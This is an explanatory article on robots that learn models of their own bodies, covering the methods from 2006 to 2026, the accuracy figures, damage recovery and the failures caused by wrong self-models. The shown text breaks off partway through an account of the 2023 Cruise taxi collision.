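# Robots that model themselves: the risks of greater self-reliance and how to extend autonomy carefully

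## What does it mean for a robot to be self-aware?

A self-modelling robot learns a representation of its own body and uses it to plan its movements. Most robots instead rely on part lengths and joint limits that an engineer measures and enters, and these stay fixed until somebody changes them. In July 2022 a team at Columbia University in New York announced a robot arm that had learned a model of its whole body from about three hours of camera footage and could then plan around obstacles and adjust to damage. Hod Lipson, the professor of mechanical engineering who directs the laboratory, called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" in Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022). He added that the arm's version was "trivial compared to that of humans", and that "we have to go slowly and carefully" to get the benefits while keeping the risks small.

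Lipson had already put the worry more bluntly in 2019, when he and his doctoral student Robert Kwiatkowski presented a simpler arm with four joints. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) reported their warning that self-awareness would make machines more resilient but "implies some loss of control", and that people should handle the technology with care. Neither remark included much detail about what control people would lose, or who or what would gain it. That depends on which abilities such an arm has, and the term "self-awareness" is too broad to identify them because it covers several that engineers build separately.

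### The terms, on one arm

Picture an arm like Columbia's: a few rigid links with a motor at each joint and a gripper at the end. Kinematics is the relation between the positions of the joints and the place of each part of the body. For a stripped-down arm with two links of lengths L₁ and L₂, moving in a flat plane with joint angles θ₁ and θ₂, the gripper sits at

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

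y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The robot gets the angles from proprioception, its internal sensing of joint positions and movement, and whoever wrote the formula supplies the lengths. An error in either makes the calculated position wrong. Suppose each link is 30 centimetres long and the sensor in the first joint slips by five degrees. With the arm stretched out, the gripper ends up about five centimetres from where the formula puts it, and no reading inside the arm looks unusual.

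Those two equations are already a small self-model, meaning an internal representation of a robot's own body that predicts what the body will do. A learned self-model replaces them with a neural network fitted to recordings of the robot moving. The network can also predict whether the body, in a given pose, fills a given point in space. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the 2022 arm, argues that this is more useful than locating the joints and gripper. A planner needs this information to keep the elbow out of a shelf while the gripper reaches past it.

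A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that turns what a robot senses into what it does. A self-model predicts the results of the robot's movements. In some robots, a planner runs candidate movements through the self-model and picks one. In others, engineers train the policy directly, without a separate self-model.

Autonomy and self-reliance are also easy to confuse, as the 2022 announcement does in the phrase "granting machines greater autonomy through self-awareness". Autonomy is the range of decisions a machine makes without a person's approval. Self-reliance is the ability to keep working through wear, damage or new tasks without an engineer. An arm that recalibrates itself after a collision but runs only one approved routine has a good deal of self-reliance and almost no autonomy. A delivery robot that picks its own routes but stops whenever a wheel jams has a good deal of autonomy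 and almost no self-reliance.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

In 1988, the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed five kinds of self-knowledge, ranging from awareness of the body in its surroundings to private experience. *Robot Self* (Prescott, 2021) reworked his scheme as a guide for building robots. Most of the scheme, such as having a life story or seeing others as selves, matters little for a robot that moves boxes. Four narrower questions matter a lot: where the robot's body is, which body is its own, what it can and cannot do, and what will happen to it.

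**Where its body is.** The Columbia arms can model this, and researchers have worked on it for two decades. A four-legged, starfish-shaped robot from Lipson's group had a self-model in 2006, though its makers had to supply the laws of physics in advance. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) describes a method that worked on two different four-joint arms and could also model the gripper end of one by itself. All of these are small machines. Josh Bongard, who built the starfish robot with Lipson and Victor Zykov, told Scientific American that modelling everything is relatively easy with "maybe eight or a dozen moving parts", and that whether the method scales up was an open question. Lipson said in Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* that a humanoid with 800 degrees of freedom might have been too complicated for the AI of the day.

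One part of self-awareness is knowing which body is one's own. If a camera shows two arms on a shared workbench, a robot has to work out which one is its own. One way is to send a command, predict what the camera should then show, and see which arm moves as predicted. *Synthesizing the temporal self* ties the sense of agency to predicting the sensory results of one's own movement, the feeling of owning a body to predicting signals from inside it, and mirror recognition to predicting how one's own actions look from outside. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) describes robots that learn the boundary between self and other by touching themselves, watching the effects of their movements, or monitoring the space close around them. Researchers have also used commercial humanoids such as Nao to study mirror recognition. But few robots have anything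 like a full skin, and there is little work on sensing the body's internal state, so their sense of this boundary is patchy. The 2022 arm hardly had to identify its own body, because it stood inside a ring of five cameras and its makers had in effect told it which body to model.

One form of self-awareness is a robot's ability to assess what it can and cannot do. The Technical University of Munich's *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (2026) describes the newest example, a robot from Ralf Römer, Angela Schoellig and their colleagues. It runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns spoken or written instructions and camera images into movements. The model also assesses whether it can carry out the task. If the uncertainty is too high, the robot stops and waits for a person, who works through the movement with it. The researchers then retrain the system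 on those uncertain cases, which Römer says reduces training by up to 20%. Each new skill goes into its own add-on module, called an adapter, so that learning it does not degrade the old ones.

The Munich announcement describes no separate model of the robot's body, so this ability seems only loosely related to the Columbia kind. Stopping when unsure protects people only if the robot is unsure at the right moments, and the reported figure measures training saved, not how often the robot attempts something it should have declined.

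To predict **what will happen to it**, a robot needs a model of its surroundings as well as of itself. A body model can predict where the robot's forearm will be in half a second, but not that somebody's hand will be there too. *Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) describes a robot with a consequence engine, a simulator inside the machine that predicts the outcome of each possible next action before the robot commits to one. Winfield thinks this makes robots safer. He credits Richard Vaughan and Mauricio Zuluaga with perhaps the first demonstration, in 2006, of a robot that used self-modelling to anticipate and avoid unsafe actions. The starfish robot of the same year modelled only its own body. A later project, also before Winfield's chapter, put simulators inside small wheeled robots.

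Researchers have built versions of all four, mostly one at a time and on different machines. In 2021, Prescott described "significant, if patchy, progress", judging that a minimal robot self already existed or was close, but that anything resembling human self-awareness was a long way off. The Munich work fills one of the gaps. It does not obviously bring the rest nearer, since a robot that is good at judging its own skill may still fail to detect that its forearm is bent.

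### The argument over the word

Lipson thinks self-awareness begins with self-simulation. He told Quanta that a system that can simulate itself is self-aware to a degree that depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it runs. He considers "Where is my hand going to move?" the same sort of question as "why am I here?", but over a shorter horizon. The definition is attractive because self-awareness so defined can be measured. His group computes the error between a learned self-model and the one an engineer would write by hand. He accepts that philosophers may reject the definition, but replies, roughly, that theirs soon turn vague.

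The problem with Lipson's definition is its breadth. If simulating itself is enough to make a system self-aware, then a factory arm running on an engineer's hand-written model is self-aware, and so are the two equations above, to a very small degree. Lipson could answer that the model has to be learned, but his definition doesn't require that, and he uses the hand-written model as his standard of comparison.

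Winfield writes that if a robot has an internal model of itself, the model "accounts for the self in self-aware". In his account, awareness is harder to justify and depends on what the robot does with the model. The robot must respond to new situations in ways that nobody programmed and that it had not already learned or evolved. Those responses must also follow from its perception of where it is, what else is nearby, and what its own actions and those of others would lead to. A controller that plugs angles into a fixed formula does not meet this standard. The 2022 arm is a borderline case, since it planned around obstacles but had no other agents to deal with. Winfield calls his own proposed robot "minimally self-aware", but says it would not pass the mirror test and would have no sentience.

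Others reserve the term "self-aware" for something more. Prescott holds that a robot or an infant can have a core self, with a body, a boundary and actions of its own, without any self-awareness. He calls this "a self that does not know it is a self". By his definition, the Columbia arm has part of a self but no awareness of it. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* is more sceptical. It discusses the starfish robot along with other work on robot bodies, and accepts that the body shapes how an agent interacts with its environment, but finds it unclear why that should explain how consciousness fits into the physical world.

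Lipson's laboratory has since changed its use of the word again. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for a self in an ordinary policy with no self-model. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop in a repeating cycle, and compared it with robots that practised a single behaviour for as long. In the robots that switched behaviours, one large group of neurons that fired together stayed comparatively stable while the others reorganised. The gap in their stability score averaged 16.9 percentage points. Freezing that group while the robot learned something new did less harm than freezing an equally large group of other neurons, but disabling it did more harm than disabling the other group. A six-legged robot and a manipulator arm also had a stable group of this kind.

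They reason that only the agent itself is common to every task, so whatever stays constant in the network must be the self. I think the experiment doesn't show this, because the simulated physics stayed constant too.

The stable neurons could encode gravity and the ground as much as the legs. Changing the body while keeping the physics fixed would help separate the two. The paper states that it offers no evidence of consciousness or self-reflective awareness.

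Despite these disagreements, the term has a narrow, functional sense in which a robot is self-aware if it has a self-model and uses it to choose its actions. A robot can meet this definition whether or not it feels anything.

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, raises a separate, moral objection. He calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at or knowingly risks "synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience in machines, because nobody can yet calculate the danger of creating suffering on a vast scale. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that this argument rests on a category error. Either way, a body model alone is not evidence of conscious experience. Metzinger holds that an unconscious system cannot suffer, and Metzinger (2006), in *Reply to Gallagher*, distinguished systems that use a model of their body from systems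 that consciously experience having one. He suggested that some advanced robots, and possibly human sleepwalkers, belong in the first group.

### Why engineers want self-reliance

Engineers also have practical reasons for wanting robots that model themselves. A hand-written model describes the machine as it left the factory, so it becomes wrong when gears loosen or, in Lipson's examples, a wheel falls off or a motor slows down. An error like that may put a screw in the wrong place in a factory, but in a driverless car it can kill people. Writing models by hand is also slow, and a robot that keeps its self-model current can use it to plan a job it has never done.

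The case is strongest where no one can make repairs, as with a rover on Mars or a vehicle on the seabed, whose operators may not be able to see what broke. In Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness* (2010), Lipson said that the more complex robots' tasks get, "the more we need them to take care of themselves", and that the less people can foresee, the more a machine has to adapt and decide by itself. He already saw a drawback to this independence, which is that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics "assume that you program the robot".

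The "loss of control" of 2019 seems fairly ordinary, in that engineers can't easily inspect a model the robot has learned of itself. An engineer can look up a link length that was typed in, but a learned self-model is a neural network, and the Columbia team struggled with several ways of visualising theirs before they could see the body it represented. If the model then updates while the robot is working, the current version may be one that no engineer has looked at.

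Columbia Engineering gives the example of a factory robot that detects something moving wrongly and could "compensate or call for assistance". Calling for assistance leaves the decision with a person, whereas a robot that compensates adjusts its control to maintain performance and keeps working while damaged, using a body model it has revised by itself. The people next to it may never learn that anything broke.

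## How does a robot learn its own body, and what can it then do without engineers?

The basic method by which a robot learns a model of its own body has changed little in twenty years. The robot moves its joints at random, which roboticists call motor babbling, and records each command along with what its sensors or cameras registered. A learning algorithm uses these records to fit a model that predicts the observation from the command. The robot can then try out movements in the model and carry out only the best one. As it works, it compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, its body has probably changed, so the robot makes new recordings and fits the model again.

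No engineer has to measure the body for any of this. Projects differ mainly in what the robot can observe and what its model can predict, and both have improved a lot since 2006.

### From tilt sensors to neural networks

The starfish robot of 2006 had eight motorised joints and could learn its own shape only from two sensors that measured how far its main body tilted. After each movement, its software built 15 candidate bodies in a physics simulator, each with limbs attached in a way that could explain the readings so far. The robot then made the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, because the result would rule out the most candidates. After 16 movements, the software used the best candidate to work out a way of walking, and the robot tried it. The robot didn't travel exactly the predicted distances, but it consistently moved forward.

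When the robot made 16 random movements instead, the software found the right body plan less often. The robot could not check its model against its real body, but disagreement among the candidate models roughly indicated how wrong they were (a rank correlation of 0.425 over 30 runs).

The 2019 arm did not use the physics simulator. Evarts reports that the arm recorded about 1,000 random trajectories of 100 points each and trained a neural network on them for just under 35 hours. The resulting self-model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres, which is a large error for an arm that has to pick things up. The arm picked up objects and dropped them in a container every time when it could correct its position between steps, but 44% of the time when it had to perform the whole movement from the self-model without feedback.

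### Planning with an occupancy function

At the centre of the 2022 arm's whole-body model is a function of a point in space and a set of joint angles:

F(x, y, z; θ₁, …, θₙ) → does the body fill this point?

The simplest version outputs a probability. Chen and colleagues instead used a signed distance, which is zero on the surface of the body, positive outside it and negative inside. Later systems output a density, which is high inside the body and zero outside it. A planner can use any of these in much the same way.

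To train the network, the team put five depth cameras around the arm, recorded its surface in random poses, and adjusted the network until its output was zero at the recorded points. The error was about 1% of the workspace. The "three hours" in the university's announcement is hard to reconcile with the preprint, which reports 7,888 real poses at around eight seconds each, or more than 17 hours in total.

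The function is useful for planning because it is differentiable, meaning that software can calculate how the output would change if any joint angle changed slightly. To make the arm touch a ball, the software keeps the network fixed, samples points p on the ball's surface, and searches for the joint angles that bring the body to those points:

θ* = argmin over θ of Σₚ F(p; θ), with every joint inside its permitted range

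It starts from thousands of random poses at once and improves each in small steps. After 500 steps, which take about three seconds on one graphics card, it keeps the best pose. Touching the ball specifically with the gripper requires a second term in the sum, which comes from a small extra network that predicts the gripper's position.

The planner uses the same function, F, to avoid obstacles. A standard planning algorithm grows a tree of possible poses outwards from the starting pose, and for each new pose it evaluates F at points on the obstacle. To discard poses in which the body would overlap an obstacle, Chen and colleagues add up the values over all the obstacle points and reject the pose if the total is at or below a small threshold. This mostly worked, though it seems an odd way to test distances, since one touching point is enough for a collision. In 100 simulated tasks with a 20-centimetre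 block in the way, the planner produced 95 routes, and 92 of them reached the target without a collision. The team also ran plans on the real arm as demonstrations, but did not report a success rate.

### Learning from one ordinary camera

*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, from the same laboratory, replaces the five calibrated depth cameras with one ordinary colour camera, so the robot needs less equipment to model itself. A flat picture contains no depth, but the method makes up for this by using the way the arm is built. The arm's first two joints turn and tilt everything above them, so turning the base in front of a fixed camera gives the same pictures as moving the camera around a stationary arm. Ten thousand small frames taken from one position therefore work as views from many sides.

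The network predicts two numbers for each point in space: a density, and a visibility, which is low if another part of the arm blocks the camera's view. For each pixel, the software multiplies the two at points along the line of sight and adds up the results:

pixel = Σₖ densityₖ × visibilityₖ

This produces a predicted silhouette. The software compares it with the real one and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The approach comes from neural radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

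With this model, a real four-joint arm traced a spiral in the air and moved around obstacles. *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* measures accuracy only by comparing images, so it is hard to say how close the gripper came to its intended position. The "ordinary video" also took some preparation: the researchers painted the arms black and blue, filmed them against a plain background, and told the software where the camera stood. They also supplied the position and size of every obstacle.

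### Controlling robots that have no joint sensors

All the models above require joint angles, but a soft robot, such as a rubbery hand, bends everywhere and may have no joints to measure. *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the joint readings with a camera image. The method, called Neural Jacobian Fields, comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

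A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities: it gives the distance and direction that part of a robot moves for a small change in each motor command. Take the two-link arm with 30-centimetre links, fully stretched out. Turning the first joint by one degree moves the gripper about a centimetre, and turning the second joint by one degree moves it half as far. The MIT network estimates such a table for every point on the robot from one picture:

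δx = J(x, I) δu

Here x is a point on the robot, I is the current image, δu is a small change in the motor commands, and δx is the resulting movement.

For training, 12 cameras film the robot for two to three hours as it carries out random commands within ranges the researchers chose as safe. The network uses a picture from one camera to predict how the image in another camera will shift. After training, the system needs only one camera. Someone specifies how points on the robot should move, the controller calculates the commands that come closest to producing that motion, and the robot moves a little. This cycle repeats about 12 times a second.

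The team tried this on four very different machines. A rigid hand with 16 joints opened and closed with errors under 3° per joint and under 4 millimetres at the fingertips. A cheap 3D-printed arm with loose gears drew shapes in the air with an average error below 6 millimetres. The test most relevant to self-reliance used a soft, wrist-like platform. The researchers hung 350 grams of weights from a rod glued to the platform, which made it visibly tilt. Without retraining, it still came within 7.3 millimetres of its target pose.

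The robot kept the same model of its body here, and frequent feedback from the camera corrected the error. This probably works as long as each motor still pushes roughly the way it used to, which is true of a robot carrying extra weight but not of one with a dead motor.

MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* acknowledges that people must repeat the training for each new robot and that the system has no sense of touch. Li and colleagues add that a camera watching a walking robot may not show whether a foot is on the ground. When it doesn't, the image is not enough to predict what a leg movement will do.

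### Finding its own body in a shared room

*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) deals with a body with many joints and a scene with somebody else in it, both of which earlier work had avoided. The Chinese team used a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid 1.32 metres tall with 29 joints. Bongard had called it an open question whether self-modelling would scale beyond a dozen or so moving parts, and the work with the G1 at least partly answers it.

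Before it can learn from video, the robot has to work out, without labels, which moving body is its own. Standard software extracts two silhouettes from each frame, one of the robot and one of a person or a second robot. The G1's joint angles at any moment should match one of the silhouettes in that moment's frame, and probably neither silhouette in a frame from another time. From that difference, the robot can learn to identify its own silhouette through a method called contrastive training.

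Two networks convert the joint angles and the silhouettes into short lists of numbers, so that software can calculate a similarity s between the angles and each silhouette. Within a frame, each silhouette k then gets a weight:

αₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ/τ), with τ = 0.003

Because τ is so small, the better match gets nearly everything: a lead of 0.01 in similarity means about 28 times the weight. The weighted mix of the two silhouettes, b, then represents the frame. Training minimises

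L = −log [ exp(f · b_own / τ′) / Σⱼ exp(f · bⱼ / τ′) ]

where f stands for the joint angles, b_own for the frame recorded at the same moment, and the sum runs over all 32 frames in a batch. The loss is low only if the joint angles match their own frame better than they match the other 31. A network that put its weight on the person could not achieve this, because the person's movements have nothing to do with the robot's joints. So the network comes to pick the robot, although nobody has told it which one that is.

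The network picked the right silhouette in 99.69% of real test frames with a person and 99.50% of simulated frames with a second, identical robot. Guessing would score 50%. A network could do well on the first test just by learning what robots look like, but that would not help it tell two identical robots apart. General-purpose vision-language models, including GPT-5.5, which has since been superseded, scored between 43% and 77% on the two tests.

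The silhouettes the network picked then served as training data for an occupancy function similar to the one-camera model from Columbia. This function did as well as one trained on perfectly labelled silhouettes, with predicted and true outlines overlapping by 0.90 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers then had the robot reach for a small night-light on a table, using the seven joints of its left arm. It succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts, with success defined as getting the centre of the hand within 10 centimetres of the light. That was close enough to switch the light on, but it is not very precise for a hand 14 centimetres long. The average closest distance was about five centimetres. In a harder version, the arm had to reach the light through a round hole, 20 centimetres across, in a board. The hand reached the light in 10 of 14 set-ups. With so few attempts, the true success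 rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 88%.

The G1 also copied whole-body poses from a video of a person, with an average error of 3.6 centimetres.

### A self-model that an engineer can read

Some recent work makes the self-model more explicit, which makes it easier for engineers to inspect. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) models how a simulated robot's body looks from any side. The model is built around eight "neural bones", and the software determines their sizes and connections by itself.

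Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, went further in October 2026. They still use a cloud of small coloured blobs, called Gaussians, to represent what the robot looks like, but describe its movement with an ordinary formula. Each joint has a screw axis, ξ, which is the line it turns around or slides along. To find the axis, the robot moves that joint alone while a camera tracks a marker on the end of the arm. The shape of the rest of the arm cancels out of the calculation, so the axis follows directly from how the marker moved. Multiplying the movements of all the joints, in order from the base to the hand, gives the position of the hand:

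T(θ) = exp(ξ̂₁θ₁) exp(ξ̂₂θ₂) … exp(ξ̂ₙθₙ)

This is a standard way of describing a robot's kinematics, except that the robot measured the numbers itself. An engineer can read them, compare them with the drawings and notice if one has changed. If the "loss of control" that Lipson and Kwiatkowski warned of comes from models that nobody can inspect, a model like this would remove much of it.

On a real six-joint arm, the self-model predicted the position of the hand with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard engineering model. When reaching for targets, the self-model produced usable movements for 14 of 15 and the standard model for 12, but the standard model was slightly more accurate on the 12 that both managed, with an error of 4.8 millimetres compared with 6.0. When the arm could track the marker and correct itself, the self-model's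 median error fell from 6.2 to 4.3 millimetres. In simulation, a four-legged robot used the same method to crawl about 25 centimetres without falling over.

Chen and Tan's robots learn less from scratch than the others. People tell the software how the joints connect, calibrate the cameras and attach the marker. They use the marker because axes estimated from pictures alone can be badly wrong.

### Recovering from damage

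Yuhang Hu, who led the one-camera study, imagines a use more ambitious than the experiments so far. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, he describes a welding arm in a car factory that gets knocked out of alignment. Instead of stopping production, it "could watch itself, tweak its movements, and get back to welding".

A robot can detect a change in its body more easily than it can identify the change. Its self-model predicts what the body should look like in the current pose, and a sudden increase in the difference between that prediction and the camera's view means that something has happened. To find out what, Chen and colleagues used their 2022 model to search for the joint angles at which the predicted body best matched the real one. If one of these inferred angles stays at 90° whatever the command, that motor has failed. If every inferred angle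 agrees with its command but the prediction still doesn't match the camera's view, the body's shape has changed. The method needs only one three-dimensional view of the arm, and knowing which motor has failed would help whoever has to repair it. The team left cases with both kinds of damage for future work.

The fastest recovery comes from a soft robot wrist that Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*. They built it from six plastic lattice tubes that stretch when twisted. Its self-model predicts the forces on the wrist from how it deforms, and a robot arm uses these predictions to follow a curved surface by touch. The team first collected about six hours of data from intact, cut and burnt tubes and used it to prepare 30 reference models of different kinds of damage. After new damage, the software finds the mix of those 30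 that best fits a minute of fresh readings, a simple calculation that requires no network retraining. The same procedure works after somebody has glued a cut tube back together, which can leave the tube stiffer or softer than it was before the cut.

| Robot | Damage | Detection | Relearning | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish robot, 2006 | Lower part of one leg removed | Unexpected sensor readings or an outside signal | More test movements, adjusting only limb sizes | Forward walking, with a new gait |
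| Columbia arm, 2019 (Evarts) | Deformed part fitted | Robot detected the change | Retrained; no time given | Pick-and-place, with "little loss of performance" |
| Columbia arm, 2022 (Chen and colleagues) | Motor cable unplugged; separately, a stick added to the gripper | Jump in prediction error | 50 new observations, about 8 minutes of training | Accuracy of the self-model; no task score |
| Columbia arm, 2025 (*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*) | Bent link fitted | Predicted and real silhouettes differed | 10 to 10,000 new images | Accuracy of the self-model; no task score |
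| Soft wrist, 2026 (Avtges and colleagues) | One tube burnt, another cut | No automatic detection described | 60 seconds of data, 4.5 seconds of computing | Contact with the surface for 85% of the path, as before the damage |

The best-documented recovery, the soft wrist's, is an average over three trials, and the wrist served only as a sensor while an undamaged arm provided the movement. For the 2022 and 2025 arms, the results show that the self-model became accurate again. An accurate model should let the planner work, but it cannot restore the reach of an arm with a dead motor, and neither paper measures how many tasks the arm could still do. The eight minutes of training in 2022 also exclude recording time, which would add nearly seven minutes for 50 observations at eight seconds per pose.

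A robot can sometimes identify damage to its body without cameras. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra, 2025) used a single cheap motion sensor on the body of a six-legged robot. The damaged robot walks with its normal gait, and software searches for the combination of missing leg segments that would make a simulated robot sway in the same way. The search takes less than ten minutes and worked with recordings from slopes, sand and rocky ground. The researchers avoided random test movements because those could damage the robot further. But an engineer wrote the simulator, and it can only remove leg segments, so the method can identify a missing foot but not a bent one.

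After damage, a robot also needs to know what it can still do. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) compares ways of ranking hazardous terrain by how likely a damaged robot is to get across. It scores each method on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A self-model from before the damage scored only about 0.6 in tests with 100 robots of each of two Unitree legged types. Rankings based on two specially designed test runs were about as accurate as those based on trying each hazard four times, and led to fewer falls. In a test on 80 more severely damaged four-legged robots, the planners chose impassable routes on fewer than 5% of missions on average, but were so cautious that they turned down between 45% and 61% of missions.

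### Adapting without a self-model

A robot can also recover by changing its policy, without finding out what is wrong with it. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015) describes a trial-and-error algorithm that adapts to many kinds of damage within minutes. In the version for a six-legged robot, a computer prepares a library of gaits in advance. If the robot loses a foot, it tries a few promising gaits and keeps the one that works. Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Recovers Instinctively* likened this approach to an instinct.

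A weakness of this approach is that a gait may work for a second and then fail. Kim (2026) addresses this in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* with software that predicts how well each of 24 gaits will hold up over repeated use, then tests up to ten of them without putting the robot back on its feet between tests. In 108 simulated cases of lost legs, broken legs and locked joints, with walking quality scored from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.086 higher than keeping the old gait and 0.106 higher than an earlier trial-and-error method. Scores stayed low after a lost or broken leg, and some of that is probably unavoidable because changing the gait can't restore the leg.

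Avtges and colleagues describe the trade-off fairly. Adapting the policy works very well for a well-defined task, but many of these methods assume the damaged robot still resembles the simulation that produced the library. Self-modelling needs more data, but it can handle larger changes, and the resulting model is useful for other tasks. Neither Avtges and colleagues nor Kim ran the obvious experiment of comparing the two approaches on the same damaged robot.

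Trial and error may well be enough for a robot that only has to walk home. A self-model seems more worthwhile when a damaged arm has to avoid hitting things, or when someone needs to know what broke. Research on trial and error often does not cover diagnosis. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated soft robots lose 20% of their actuators, assumes the damage is known and excludes fault diagnosis.

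### What people still provide

"Without engineers" mostly means without the engineer who used to write the body model. The visual methods still need someone to set up and calibrate cameras, and the robot needs those cameras again whenever it relearns its body. The G1 relies on one fixed camera about two metres in front of it, so a robot that breaks an arm in another room could not use the method there. The 2025 Columbia paper suggests that a mobile robot could carry a camera that watches its arm, which would help.

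People also choose the goals. Researchers told the 2022 arm to touch the sphere, as Columbia Engineering notes, and researchers also chose the night-light and spiral tasks. A self-model doesn't give a robot a reason to do one thing rather than another. Robots depend on people for power and repairs too. An arm can learn to work around a dead motor, but somebody has to replace the motor, and the researchers had to glue the soft wrist back together.

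The G1 needed an external support to stay upright when it copied a person's movements. Its self-model describes the shape of its body in each pose but not weight, force or contact with the ground, so it cannot predict whether a pose will make the robot fall over. According to Chen, Gao and colleagues, humanoids that can copy movements while standing freely rely on people to supply models of their bodies and dynamics.

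## What goes wrong when a robot's picture of itself is wrong, or hides a fault?

A robot that plans with a self-model can carry out its plan exactly and still hit something if its body differs slightly from the model. A robot that compensates well for faults can keep working normally while its body deteriorates, so nobody has a reason to inspect it.

### An arm that is five degrees out

Take an arm one metre long, held straight out from the shoulder, whose shoulder sensor has slipped by 5°. The hand's real and calculated positions lie 5° apart on a circle with a radius of one metre, and the straight-line distance between them is

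2 × 1 m × sin(2.5°) ≈ 0.087 m

That is about 87 millimetres, roughly the width of a palm.

The error grows with distance from the faulty joint. The elbow, halfway along the arm, is 44 millimetres out of place. The same slip in a wrist 20 centimetres from the fingertips would move the fingertips by 17 millimetres. If a planner keeps the whole arm 50 millimetres from every obstacle, that margin still protects the elbow, but the hand can hit one.

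If the joint has only one sensor, the controller has nothing to compare the reading with. A second sensor or a camera would reveal the slip. This is a good argument for self-models that learn from video, because software can compare where the body should be with where it appears to be. But that only works if the robot can find its own body in the picture.

### Ghosts and phantom limbs

The G1 humanoid learns its shape from silhouettes that its software has identified as its own. To test how much misidentification matters, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the robot's silhouettes with those of the other body in the scene and trained the self-model on the mixture. The overlap between the predicted body and the true one was 0.902 when every silhouette was correct, 0.867 when 90% were, and 0.716 when 70% were. It fell to 0.107 at 50%, when a silhouette was as likely to show the other body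 as the robot.

The average overlap score fell only from 0.902 to 0.867, but an average doesn't show where the errors are. Even mild corruption produced what the researchers call "ghost occupancy", patches of space around the other body that the model counted as part of the robot. A ghost patch next to a person lowers the score much as a missing sliver of the robot's own forearm does.

The danger of a ghost depends on what the robot uses the model for. If a planner checks possible poses against a known obstacle, as in the G1 experiments, a ghost would mostly make it reject safe movements. But many robots also delete their own body from the camera's view before looking for obstacles, so that they don't mistake their own arms for obstacles. A ghost could make such a robot delete part of a bystander from the view. Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

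The researchers also corrupted the data on purpose, adding far more mistakes than the real system makes. But random swaps are probably a mild kind of error. If somebody always works at the robot's left side, half hidden by its arm, the software might make the same mistake every day, and more data would not average it out. The researchers also acknowledge that any failure in the software that extracts the silhouettes would carry through to the self-model.

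Changing the background behind the robot can easily cause such failures. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, tested the one-camera method from Columbia, which separates the arm from its background by colour. They built a similar arm with black links and used backgrounds of leaves, pigeons and laboratory clutter. The extracted silhouettes overlapped the true ones by only 0.15 to 0.25. In the laboratory scene, dark objects caused errors, and in one of the pigeon scenes the software classed parts of a roof as robot. A neural network trained to recognise the robot raised the overlap to between 0.67 and 0.71, but about 30% of the combined area of the extracted and true silhouettes was still wrong.

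The self-model's error also rose three- to fivefold when Rezvani and colleagues added blur, speckle or electronic noise to the pictures. Filtering brought it back to around 0.006, close to its normal level. This implies that the unfiltered errors were well above 0.010, the error a robot gets by simply looking up the most similar pose in its records. A self-model trained on bad pictures can therefore be worse than no self-model. The researchers chose the filter to match the kind of noise they had added, but a robot in a dusty factory wouldn't know which kind it had.

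A self-model can also be wrong when the data are accurate but too sparse. In Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself*, Lipson recalled that the 2006 starfish robot "spontaneously developed 'phantom limb' syndrome", with limbs in its model that its body didn't have. The robot's tilt readings could fit more than one body. Lipson told this as an anecdote and didn't say how often it happened. A phantom limb would mainly make a planner too cautious, because the planner would steer the extra limb around obstacles. Leaving out a real limb is more dangerous, since the planner could swing that limb into somebody.

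### The Cruise collision

These laboratory errors hurt nobody, but in October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco seriously injured a woman after its software misjudged what had happened to the car's body. Although the car had no learned self-model like Columbia's, its software had to work out where on the car an impact had landed and whether the car was free to move. A damaged robot needs the same sort of self-diagnosis.

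At about 9:29 p.m., a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour, throwing her into the next lane, in front of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

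The second movement was meant as a safety measure. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a subsystem chooses the car's response to a collision based on what the car hit, how severe the impact seems and which part of the car it affected. In many cases the car pulls over to clear the road, and in others it stays where it is.

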